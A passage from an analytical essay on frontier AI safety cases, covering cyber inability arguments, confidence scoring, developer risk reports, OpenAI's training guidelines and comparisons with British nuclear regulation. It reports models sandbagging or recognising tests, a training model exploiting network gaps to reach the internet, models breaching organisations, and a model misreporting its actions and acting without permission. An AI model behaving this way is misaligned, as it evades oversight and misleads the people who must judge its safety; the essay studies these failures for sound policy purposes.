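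Testers cannot attack a real power system, so they use proxy tasks that stand in for the attack. The template uses capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of text. People at each skill level attempt the puzzles without the model to set a baseline. The model then attempts them alone, with hints from a tester, or as an assistant to human volunteers. If the model scores no higher than the apprentices, the developer concludes that it would not raise a non-expert to apprentice level.

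| What has to be true | Evidence | Defeaters that the template records |
|---|---|---|
| The developer has found the easiest ways to cause unacceptable harm | Published risk studies, outside experts | Governments may keep some attack methods secret |
| A model that fails the puzzles could not help with a real attack | Expert opinion, experiments with people of known skill | Commercial pressure may lead testers to choose puzzles the model does badly on; combined scores may miss real abilities |
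| The testers got the model's best performance | Records of their methods, extra training on the puzzles, independent review | Attackers may have better data or tools; the model may hide its abilities |
| Novel attacks pose no risk | Monitoring, a plan for revising the case, an emergency shutdown procedure | Harm may come too fast; developers have strong reasons not to shut a model down |

The pass mark is too generous for the claim. A model that exactly equalled the apprentices would pass, although by the template's own definition it would already give a non-expert uplift. Chance can also let a stronger model pass. Suppose, with invented numbers, that apprentices solve 40% of the puzzles on average and the model solves 17 out of 50, or 34%. A model that could solve 45% of such puzzles in the long run would solve 17 or fewer about 8% of the time. Goemans and colleagues recommend conservative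 thresholds to allow for better tools after release, but a developer needs some of that margin to allow for chance.

The reasoning from easy attacks to hard ones is also doubtful. A model that gives beginners little help might still help professionals attack many more targets. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of uplift leaves out larger or more frequent attacks and attacks that a model carries out by itself. They also considered it very unlikely that the models of 2024 could deliberately do badly on tests. Developers can no longer assume this, because models now often recognise when someone is testing them.

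The argument is weakest on novel attacks. The claim is that the model poses no risk of them, but the evidence shows only that the developer would notice an attack and respond. A response might limit the harm, but that does not show that the model cannot cause it. The response would also fail completely if the developer had published the model for anyone to download, because nobody could then switch off all the copies.

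The central premise of an inability argument, that the model lacks the ability to help attackers, no longer holds for the leading models of late 2026. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports Anthropic's disclosure that two Claude models, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, and an internal model broke into three real organisations during misconfigured tests. A malicious software package that Mythos 5 published ran on 15 systems. These incidents do not measure how much a novice would gain from the models. But an inability argument has to hold in every realistic setting without safeguards, and it is hard to believe that a data analyst with unrestricted access to such models would be no more dangerous than before. Developers can still use the argument for weaker models, but they need a different argument about cyberattacks for the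 strongest ones.

### Confidence in the inability argument

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, by Barrett and colleagues, applies Assurance 2.0 to this template. They focused on novel attacks and filled in the missing argument with hypothetical details. In their example, monitoring detects every novel attack within a day, staff revise the safety case within another five days, and the company takes the model offline within one more, so the whole response takes at most seven days. Another part of the argument is that no past novel attack cost more than $1 billion in the seven days after its detection, so an AI-enabled attack would not either. This leaves out any damage before detection, and Barrett and colleagues note that attackers have sometimes gone unnoticed for weeks.

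One study used language models in place of human experts in the Delphi procedure, to get probabilities that other people could reproduce. Fifty copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, each played one of 40 roles, such as an economist or a policy analyst. The procedure stopped when the standard deviation of the answers fell below 10 percentage points, or after five rounds. It gave the most weight to the copies whose answers varied least between rounds.

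To check this panel, Barrett and colleagues gave it 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus about events after the model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated than the website's human forecasters, even though the humans had more recent information. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the panel gave less extreme probabilities and a forecaster can be well calibrated without being good at telling likely events from unlikely ones.

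They then asked the panel how likely each of the template's eight defeaters was to be right. The panel gave seven of them between 62% and 73%, including 71% for harm outpacing monitoring and 67% for developers having reasons to avoid a shutdown. It gave only 19% to the eighth, that a scheming model would get around the extra training. The chance that none of the eight is right is at most 27%, because the most likely one has a 73% chance of being right. If the eight were independent, that chance would be about 1 in 3,700. These figures apply before anyone tries to fix the problems, and Barrett and colleagues expected further work to remove or reduce most of them.

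Across ten repetitions of the procedure, the answers varied by only 4 to 7 percentage points, so the method is repeatable, but its answers could still be wrong. Copies of one model share the same training, so fifty of them provide far less evidence than fifty independent experts would. The panel also gave seven very different worries almost the same probability, perhaps because it was responding to how plausible each one sounded.

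For the calculation of overall confidence, Barrett and colleagues used illustrative figures instead. They gave the three steps of the seven-day response 60%, 90% and 80%. The side-claims behind those steps got 80%, 90% and 70%, and the side-claim that joins the steps together got 80%. If all seven are independent, confidence in the seven-day response is

0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 0.17.

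The seven doubts add up to 150%, so the guaranteed minimum confidence is zero. To reach 95% by either method, each of the seven would need a confidence of about 99.3%. The fragment is a small part of the full case, which would require even higher confidence in each part.

Barrett and colleagues also proposed a way to decide which defeaters to investigate first. Those that threaten the logic of the argument come before all others, followed by those that would force large changes to the system. The rest get a score:

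(probability that the defeater is right + gain in confidence if it is wrong) / effort.

In their example, the doubt that novel attacks may go undetected for weeks scores (0.75 + 0.08)/0.6, or 1.38. The doubt that managers under pressure may ignore the shutdown procedure scores (0.65 + 0.03)/0.8, or 0.85. The gain in confidence hardly affects this ranking, since the first doubt would still score 1.25 if refuting it brought no gain. Teams can weight the terms differently, and Barrett and colleagues advise them to test how much the ranking depends on the weights.

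They found the numbers hard to justify for several reasons. Many of the basic probabilities are guesses about the future, such as whether executives would withdraw a profitable model. The steps are not independent, because the same staff and budget may support all of them. A more thorough case contains more claims, so it gets a lower score. The method also requires engineers to assess the risk from any doubt they decide to accept, which they can hardly do for a kind of attack that nobody has imagined. No one has settled how much confidence is enough, and even 95% may be far too low when the possible harm is severe.

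Practitioners share these reservations. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people who work on safety cases, 13 of whom viewed numerical confidence negatively and only one positively. They conclude that the numbers are best for comparing versions of an argument, and think a more realistic goal is for developers and regulators to reach a detailed shared understanding of the risks.

### What developers publish

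Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months. The first, a trial run in October 2025, was *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). It concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe.

The sabotage section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) is mainly a trustworthiness argument. One claim is about what to expect of the model before seeing any test results, based on evidence including experience with earlier models, the behaviour that training encourages and the difficulty of producing a subtly misaligned model. Another is about the tests themselves, which found some misalignment in particular contexts but no dangerous and coherent misaligned goals. An assessor using conservative Bayesian inference would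 have to express the first claim as a number.

METR reviewed several of these documents and saw nonpublic material. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6, found that the report generally presented its evidence clearly but needed more analysis in places. METR was more critical of another part of the February risk report, which argued that Anthropic's models posed very low catastrophic risk from automating research and development. *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* states that the report does not adequately support this conclusion. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says METR questioned the methodology but agreed that the risk was low.

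In its next report, published on 14 August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). It also rated the risk from automated research "low", but with less conviction, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), because its models had reached the top of its best task-based tests. It is unclear from outside whether this second rating changed, because ai.rud.is describes it as unchanged, whereas METR had described the February conclusion as "very low".

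A third rating changed because Anthropic's filters that block conversations about biological weapons had been off for eleven months on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* explains that a setting meant for internal use had switched off both the filters and their logs. About 50,000 contractors had exchanged some 133 million messages with the models on those platforms. Many of the firms that recruited them could not have screened out even an unsophisticated malicious applicant.

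Anthropic then had its model Claude Sonnet 5 search the exchanges, and it flagged 1,197. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. People read those 62 and a sample of 30 of the deliberate tests. They found no clearly worrying malicious use, although a handful might have had both harmless and harmful purposes. This is reasonable evidence that nobody made obvious use of the gap, but the search could find only what Sonnet 5 recognised as dangerous. Anthropic concluded that other undiscovered problems of this kind were now more likely, and it raised its rating for chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low but not negligible".

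The episode resembles a fault that Haddon-Cave found in military safety cases, which described how aircraft were designed rather than their actual condition. Any argument that assumed the filters covered all traffic had a false premise from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026.

Anthropic also had Claude Mythos 5 review the misalignment section before publication, with access to internal messages, confidential documents and source code. After 24 minutes, according to Clubic, the model judged the section honest and broadly faithful to what the company believed. It also criticised one passage as more reassuring than the facts supported, because a mechanism for excluding certain research documents from the training data had failed repeatedly. People can check that criticism, so it is much more useful than the general verdict. The verdict would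 count as evidence only under a deference argument, which requires good grounds to trust the adviser, and the section under review was about whether Anthropic's models could be trusted.

Outside review of the August report was more limited. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could request an external review but had not done so. Anthropic's policy, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, commits the company only to "work towards a practice of" seeking such reviews.

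Other companies' arguments are often less explicit. Feakins and colleagues treat system cards, the documents that developers publish about a model's tests and safeguards, as implicit arguments about risk. In their example, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that a training method had reduced scheming from over 10% to under 1%. To use this result in a safety case, a developer would have to show that the rate in tests applies to real use and that the remaining scheming is acceptable.

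METR has also tried writing an assessment itself. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examines the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating outside their developers' control. All four companies took part. An outside assessor writes the safety argument in place of the company that wants to use the model, but still depends on that company for information.

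Ratings such as "low" avoid false precision, which is why Goemans and colleagues preferred words for their own top claim. But nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the change from "very low" to "low" meant that the risk had doubled or grown a hundredfold, and nobody can compare "low" with a limit such as the 0.1% that Clymer and colleagues suggest. Barrett and colleagues would give decision-makers a numerical confidence, along with separate ratings for the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument and the degree of scientific agreement. Even without the number, these ratings would distinguish a risk that strong evidence shows to be low from one that only looks low because the tests are no longer informative.

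### The objection from safety engineering

Feakins and colleagues argue that safety cases for AI leave out much of the established practice they are named after. They object mainly that the cases start too late. A typical AI case is an argument that a finished model is safe to release because tests revealed no dangerous behaviour. In aerospace, they write, a system is safe to deploy because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash".

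Under one proposal, developers would begin the safety case before training a model and maintain it until they retire the model. The case would record, for example, whether the developer had removed information about weapons from the training data, and whether managers had considered the danger of a design whose reasoning people cannot read. The proposal's example covers two hazards: knowledge useful for making weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' aims. For each hazard, the argument uses separate evidence from development, deployment and the period after release.

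They also object that Goemans and colleagues support the claim about novel attacks directly with evidence, without an argument to connect the two. Barrett and colleagues' seven-day response is an attempt at such an argument, and it shows how many doubtful assumptions the original diagram left out.

Clymer and colleagues want a third party to argue in a "risk case" that the system is dangerous, so that regulators can weigh both sides as in a trial. Feakins and colleagues reply that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases, and that authorities such as the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them. That is a weak reason to dismiss a risk case submitted alongside a safety case, since the opposing case would help counter the confirmation bias that Leveson described.

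Feakins and colleagues have more trouble with extreme harms. If risk is probability multiplied by severity, and human extinction is treated as infinitely severe, even a tiny probability of it gives an infinite risk. They suggest the British rule on grossly disproportionate cost, but if the harm is infinite, no precaution is too expensive, so the rule sets no limit on precautions either.

Researchers at the University of York, including Habli, who also worked on the critique with Feakins, had already proposed a broader kind of case in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025). They call for cases that are balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced case considers safety together with other ethical concerns, such as privacy and fairness. An integrated case connects the technical evidence with the social and ethical arguments. A grounded case follows established safety practice, including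 close attention to the setting in which people use the system.

For an AI assistant in a hospital, a BIG argument would cover how much doctors rely on its advice, what happens to patients' data and who checks its mistakes. The inability argument would be the same in a hospital as anywhere else, because it claims that the underlying model could not help a hacker in any realistic setting. The BIG approach suits a system with a known purpose but gives less guidance on a model that anyone can use for anything.

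Defenders of the newer AI cases can reply that established practice depends on a kind of theory that does not yet exist for frontier models. An aircraft engineer's early decisions count as evidence because engineers can use theories of airflow and metal fatigue to predict how those decisions will affect the finished aircraft. Developers have no comparable theory for predicting how much a change in the training data reduces the chance that a model will deceive people. Goemans and colleagues add that frontier models are so opaque and can do so many things that nobody can be sure a safety analysis is complete.

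Feakins and colleagues accept part of this. They expect mathematical proof and many other quantitative methods to be difficult to apply to frontier AI. They also say that one of the greatest obstacles is the lack of industry standards from which to derive safety requirements. But they argue that developers can still identify and reduce hazards, and record which risks remain and who accepted them.

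Without a theory, a record of careful development shows that the developer took precautions, but not how well they worked. But some precautions don't need a theory. For example, Anthropic could have discovered the gap in its filters by regularly sending a forbidden request through every platform that used its models and checking whether the filters blocked it.

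## Using a safety case to decide on training and release

A safety case affects a decision only if somebody has to act on it. Decision-makers need to know in advance how much risk is acceptable, who can refuse approval, how to treat remaining doubts, and which later events reopen the case. British nuclear regulation covers all four questions, but developers and governments were still working out their answers for frontier AI at the end of 2026.

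### How Britain decides about reactors

ONR, the nuclear regulator, publishes targets for the risk that accidents at a nuclear site pose to people nearby. For any one person, the chance of death should be below one in 10,000 a year. ONR's objective is one in a million, and its inspectors normally stop asking for improvements once a plant achieves that. An operator that meets the limit of one in 10,000 must still make the risk as low as reasonably practicable, a rule known as ALARP. The usual interpretation comes from a 1949 court case about a miner who died when an unsupported roadway collapsed. The judges held that an employer could leave out a precaution only if its cost was grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

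Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reactor has a one-in-50,000 chance of a severe accident each year and 20 years left to run. A second emergency pump would cut the chance to one in 200,000. The accident would do £20 billion of harm, counting deaths, evacuation and the clean-up. Over the reactor's remaining life, the pump would prevent expected harm worth

(1/50,000 − 1/200,000) × £20 billion × 20 = £6 million.

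The pump costs £25 million, about four times as much, so an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits would reject it. Under ALARP, the operator can leave it out only by showing that the difference is gross. The law sets no multiple, but if the regulator used a multiple of ten, the operator would have to install any such pump that cost less than £60 million.

The answer also depends on the risk figures in the safety case. If the true chance of an accident were one in 10,000 and the pump still cut it to a quarter of that, the benefit would be £30 million, and the pump would be worth buying even without ALARP. So doubt about a low risk figure is a reason to add safeguards.

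ONR can refuse permission to build a reactor, start it or restart it after a maintenance shutdown, and it can order an operator to shut down a running reactor. When the evidence doesn't support a claim, the operator can make a weaker one and rely more on other safeguards, as happened at Sizewell B.

A nuclear safety case also sets limits that the plant must operate within. At Hunterston B in Scotland, one limit was 350 cracks in the graphite bricks of a reactor's core, because a distorted core could obstruct the control rods. In 2018 engineers estimated that one of the two reactors had passed this limit. That reactor stayed shut until August 2020, when ONR accepted a new safety case and let it run for about six more months.

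### What OpenAI asks for before training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores it gets. OpenAI thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any such training of a frontier model. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star". It says the "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability" makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. A reactor's behaviour will probably change little from one year to the next, but further training may give a model abilities or habits that the tested version lacked.

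The documents must cover three safeguards: training the model to behave as intended, containment, and monitoring. Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes the approval procedure. After the training team finishes its case, another employee looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent that includes an independent view of the risk. The training team must respond. A head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist then review the case, and any one of them can veto the training run. The senior leader in charge of the run is accountable for the case and the handling of any incident, and safety counts in performance reviews. Auditors must have enough access to check whether the case is valid.

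The required dissent is a sensible protection against the confirmation bias that Leveson described. Because each reviewer has a veto, the other two cannot outvote the head of safety. But all three reviewers work for the company that wants the model, whereas ONR is not part of the operators it regulates.

The guidelines also require staff to start a plan to pause all affected training runs if somebody finds a problem that might invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw. A run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. After a serious incident, OpenAI would investigate the cause, publish its findings and notify any outsiders affected.

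The acceptance threshold is less definite. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines call for specific thresholds at which a model's recognition of tests would block progress. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they do not apply to later use inside or outside the company. For release, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its 2025 policy on dangerous capabilities, requires that the risks of highly capable models be "sufficiently minimized". Two reviewers who agreed on the size of a risk could still disagree about whether it met that standard. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

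Mowshowitz welcomes the guidelines but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He is uneasy about relying on lists of risks, which may omit the one that matters. He would also give vetoes to both the board and technical staff. He wants any attempted misbehavior by a model to count as an incident, even if a safeguard stops it or the model abandons it. This would give reviewers many more warnings, because failed attempts are likely to be more common than successful ones.

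### What the new rules have stopped

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) states that the company has introduced safety cases and requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before release to outside customers. These reviews assess whether the combined safeguards are sufficient for the model's abilities and for what it can access. The advisory group "may" review the decisions, so it is unclear how often it does.

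OpenAI had already halted work over a failure in its safeguards. On 20 September a model in training exploited a gap in the network controls and gained limited access to the internet. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. Similarly, a single finding kept a reactor shut at Hunterston B. Hunterston's operator needed ONR's permission to restart, but OpenAI decided for itself when to resume.

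In late September OpenAI also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it said was not affected by that halt. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said in a Wall Street Journal interview quoted by Mowshowitz that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, sometimes misreporting what it had or hadn't done. It was also more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, and at times turned to outside tools even when that might be unsafe. OpenAI hopes to train later models from the same base.

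The decision shows that poor test results can stop a release at a leading company. It is weaker evidence about safety cases, because the tests found evidence of bad behaviour, which would be a reason to hold back a model under almost any system. OpenAI's loss was also limited, because GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and still on sale. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision as a normal part of business, because users would not have liked the model.

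Inconclusive evidence is a better test of a safety-case system. As 80,000 Hours reported, testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether the earlier Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it. A reactor operator who could not show that the reactor was safe would not get permission to start it. If OpenAI applied the same burden of proof to its models, it would have to hold back some that had not failed any test.

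### Reviewers outside the company

Britain has given its AI testers far less authority than its nuclear inspectors. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk and that dangers now emerge during development. The institute wants to help establish best practice that could later inform formal standards, but states that it is "not seeking to mandate requirements". It also lacks the power to mandate them. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute cannot legally compel companies to share their models and relies on their goodwill.

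*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by the parliamentary Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in Britain's rules for AI. These include the lack of defined risk thresholds, independent checks on safety claims, proof of safety before release and any power to halt deployment. Companies' voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that they will act when the government's assessment of a model differs from their own. The committee concludes that the government, accountable to Parliament, must ultimately decide which risks society should accept.

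Some companies are letting outsiders look more closely. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, four groups that test or study AI models, to assess its models and safeguards alongside its safety cases. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, gives the terms for Apollo, which will have six people working inside the company for four months. They will examine four claims:

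- training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions
- strong tests do not provoke subversion
- models have not attempted it during internal use
- the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any removal affects its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz considers the assessors well chosen but says the terms fall short of Altman's pledge in September to give evaluators the same access as employees. Apollo's reports could embarrass OpenAI, but only OpenAI's executives have a veto under the company's guidelines for training.

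Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to Mowshowitz. Common standards could help auditors recognize good evidence, but they would not require a company to hire an auditor or obey one. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that would have required yearly independent audits, but the governor vetoed it. A later state law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they use outside assessors but does not require an audit. Florida's attorney general has asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until third parties have approved its safeguards.

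Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for binding rules in an essay of 30 November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Asianet Newsable reports that he wants companies to assess safety, alignment and security before they train a new frontier model or use it internally. The government or a third party would have to test the models, and public authorities could block a release that posed an unacceptable risk. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait. It has also delayed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment work, and may extend the delay if it is not satisfied by then.

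### The case for tying progress to safety cases

Supporters think developers should have to justify going ahead, rather than others having to prove a danger first. *Safety cases for frontier AI* proposed in 2024 that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, extended the idea to progress as a whole in a post published a few hours after Amodei's essay. They proposed that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. The limits could rise as safety techniques improved, and companies could use different technical methods as long as they met the same standard.

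A common standard would also reduce the penalty for caution. OpenAI says its September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and it did not know whether other companies applied comparable standards. If every company needed an accepted safety case to continue, one with weak safeguards could not get ahead by skipping safety work. In a post quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, OpenAI adds that standards can create "shared definitions of high-quality evidence".

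Somebody has to measure capability to know when the next case is due. Altman and Brockman suggest using perplexity together with other tests. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. If the model gives the words (or parts of words) that actually occur probabilities p₁ to p_N, its perplexity is

exp(−(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ).

A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Lower values mean better predictions. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the values are hard to compare between companies and do not reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore make a model much more capable without reaching the perplexity at which it would need a new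 safety case. OpenAI has published its own values, but outsiders cannot verify them.

The proposals differ most on who can refuse.

| System | When the developer or operator must provide evidence | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| British nuclear regulation | Before construction, start-up and major changes | ONR, by law |
| OpenAI's September guidelines | Before starting or continuing reinforcement learning on a frontier model | Any of three senior reviewers at OpenAI |
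| Altman and Brockman's proposal | Before each capability threshold | Left open |
| Amodei's proposal | Before training or internal use, with outside testing | Public authorities, if lawmakers agree |

### The objection that control comes too late

In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Westover (2026) supports slowing AI progress but thinks safety cases are the wrong way to do it. The system he criticizes would require a company to convince outside auditors before it deploys a model, and to halt development until it has dealt with their concerns.

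His first objection would apply even if auditors could predict perfectly whether a deployment would cause harm. He compares the plan to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than expected. A rival could steal a dangerous model, or the discoveries behind it, before its developer deployed it. A promise to stop later is less convincing to other companies and countries than stopping now, and a sudden halt might leave too little time for an international agreement. Companies would also have a reason to avoid tests in which their models might misbehave, so people would know less about what the models could do.

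British nuclear regulation avoids much of this by starting early. An operator must satisfy the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) before building a reactor and again before starting it, and ONR also regulates security at nuclear sites. Westover's objection therefore applies mainly to regulation that covers only deployment. OpenAI's guidelines apply during training, and Amodei would require a safety and security assessment before training begins. If the law also required a fixed set of tests, companies could not protect themselves by avoiding those tests.

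The problem of braking distance is harder to solve. The crack limit at Hunterston B could stop the reactor well short of danger because engineers could estimate the number of cracks and study how a cracked core would behave. Nobody has a comparable measure of how close a model in training is to escaping control. OpenAI can stop further output from its research workloads within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家, but this does not stop a competitor or recover a stolen discovery. The best reply to Westover is to require the safety case earlier, set the limit with a large margin, and treat theft as a separate danger with its own rules. Regulators would still have to guess how large the margin must be.

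### The objection that nobody can make the case

Westover's second objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of serious harm is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgements without firm principles, while companies would face strong pressure to continue. He expects that dangerous models would pass and their developers would gain a stamp of approval.

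If auditors followed the nuclear rule and rejected every unconvincing case, his premise would lead to the opposite result. No dangerous model could pass, and development would stop at that level until somebody learned how to make a convincing case. The nuclear industry accepted a similar restriction at Darlington, where engineers did not change the protection software because they could not show that a change would be safe.

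Westover in effect predicts that auditors would not be so strict, and some evidence supports this. Officials signed off the Nimrod safety case with serious risks unresolved, and OpenAI released the earlier Astra on inconclusive evidence. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence against the prediction, but OpenAI gave up less by shelving that model than it would by stopping all progress beyond its best one.

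Supporters can answer that nuclear regulation also began before its methods were mature. Britain required safety cases from 1965, more than 30 years before the 1997 American procedure for consulting experts on earthquake hazards. However, reactor engineers had the kind of physical theory that AI developers lack. The lesson for AI is mainly about institutions. The person who judges the case should not work for the applicant, and should refuse approval if unconvinced. Neither rule requires a mature science, although auditors without one will sometimes reject safe models or accept dangerous ones.

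Westover also worries that auditors with so much discretion might favour some companies, and that a pause might last too long, delaying the benefits of AI or letting an adversary build it first. Publishing the auditors' principles and the reasons for each decision would reduce the risk of favouritism. Long pauses are a real drawback of strict review, as the shutdown of more than two years at Hunterston B shows. Westover accepts some delay because he thinks the United States is several months ahead of China and has time to slow down.

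As a stopgap, he would prefer simple limits that do not depend on anyone's assessment of risk. Governments could forbid companies to use models less than six months old for AI research, or limit how much computing power they use for it. Meanwhile, companies would improve their security, researchers would develop a science of risk assessment, and governments would seek an international ban on building more powerful AI until it could be built safely.

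An inspector can check a model's age much more easily than a long argument about its intentions. But a six-month wait delays a harmless model as long as a dangerous one, and it makes the dangerous one safer only if somebody uses the time to find and fix the fault. Amodei's proposal combines a waiting period with assessments and a power to block. A stricter version would extend the restriction beyond the waiting period until the developer had made a case that convinced an independent regulator. A weak science of risk assessment would then lead to longer delays instead of easier approvals.
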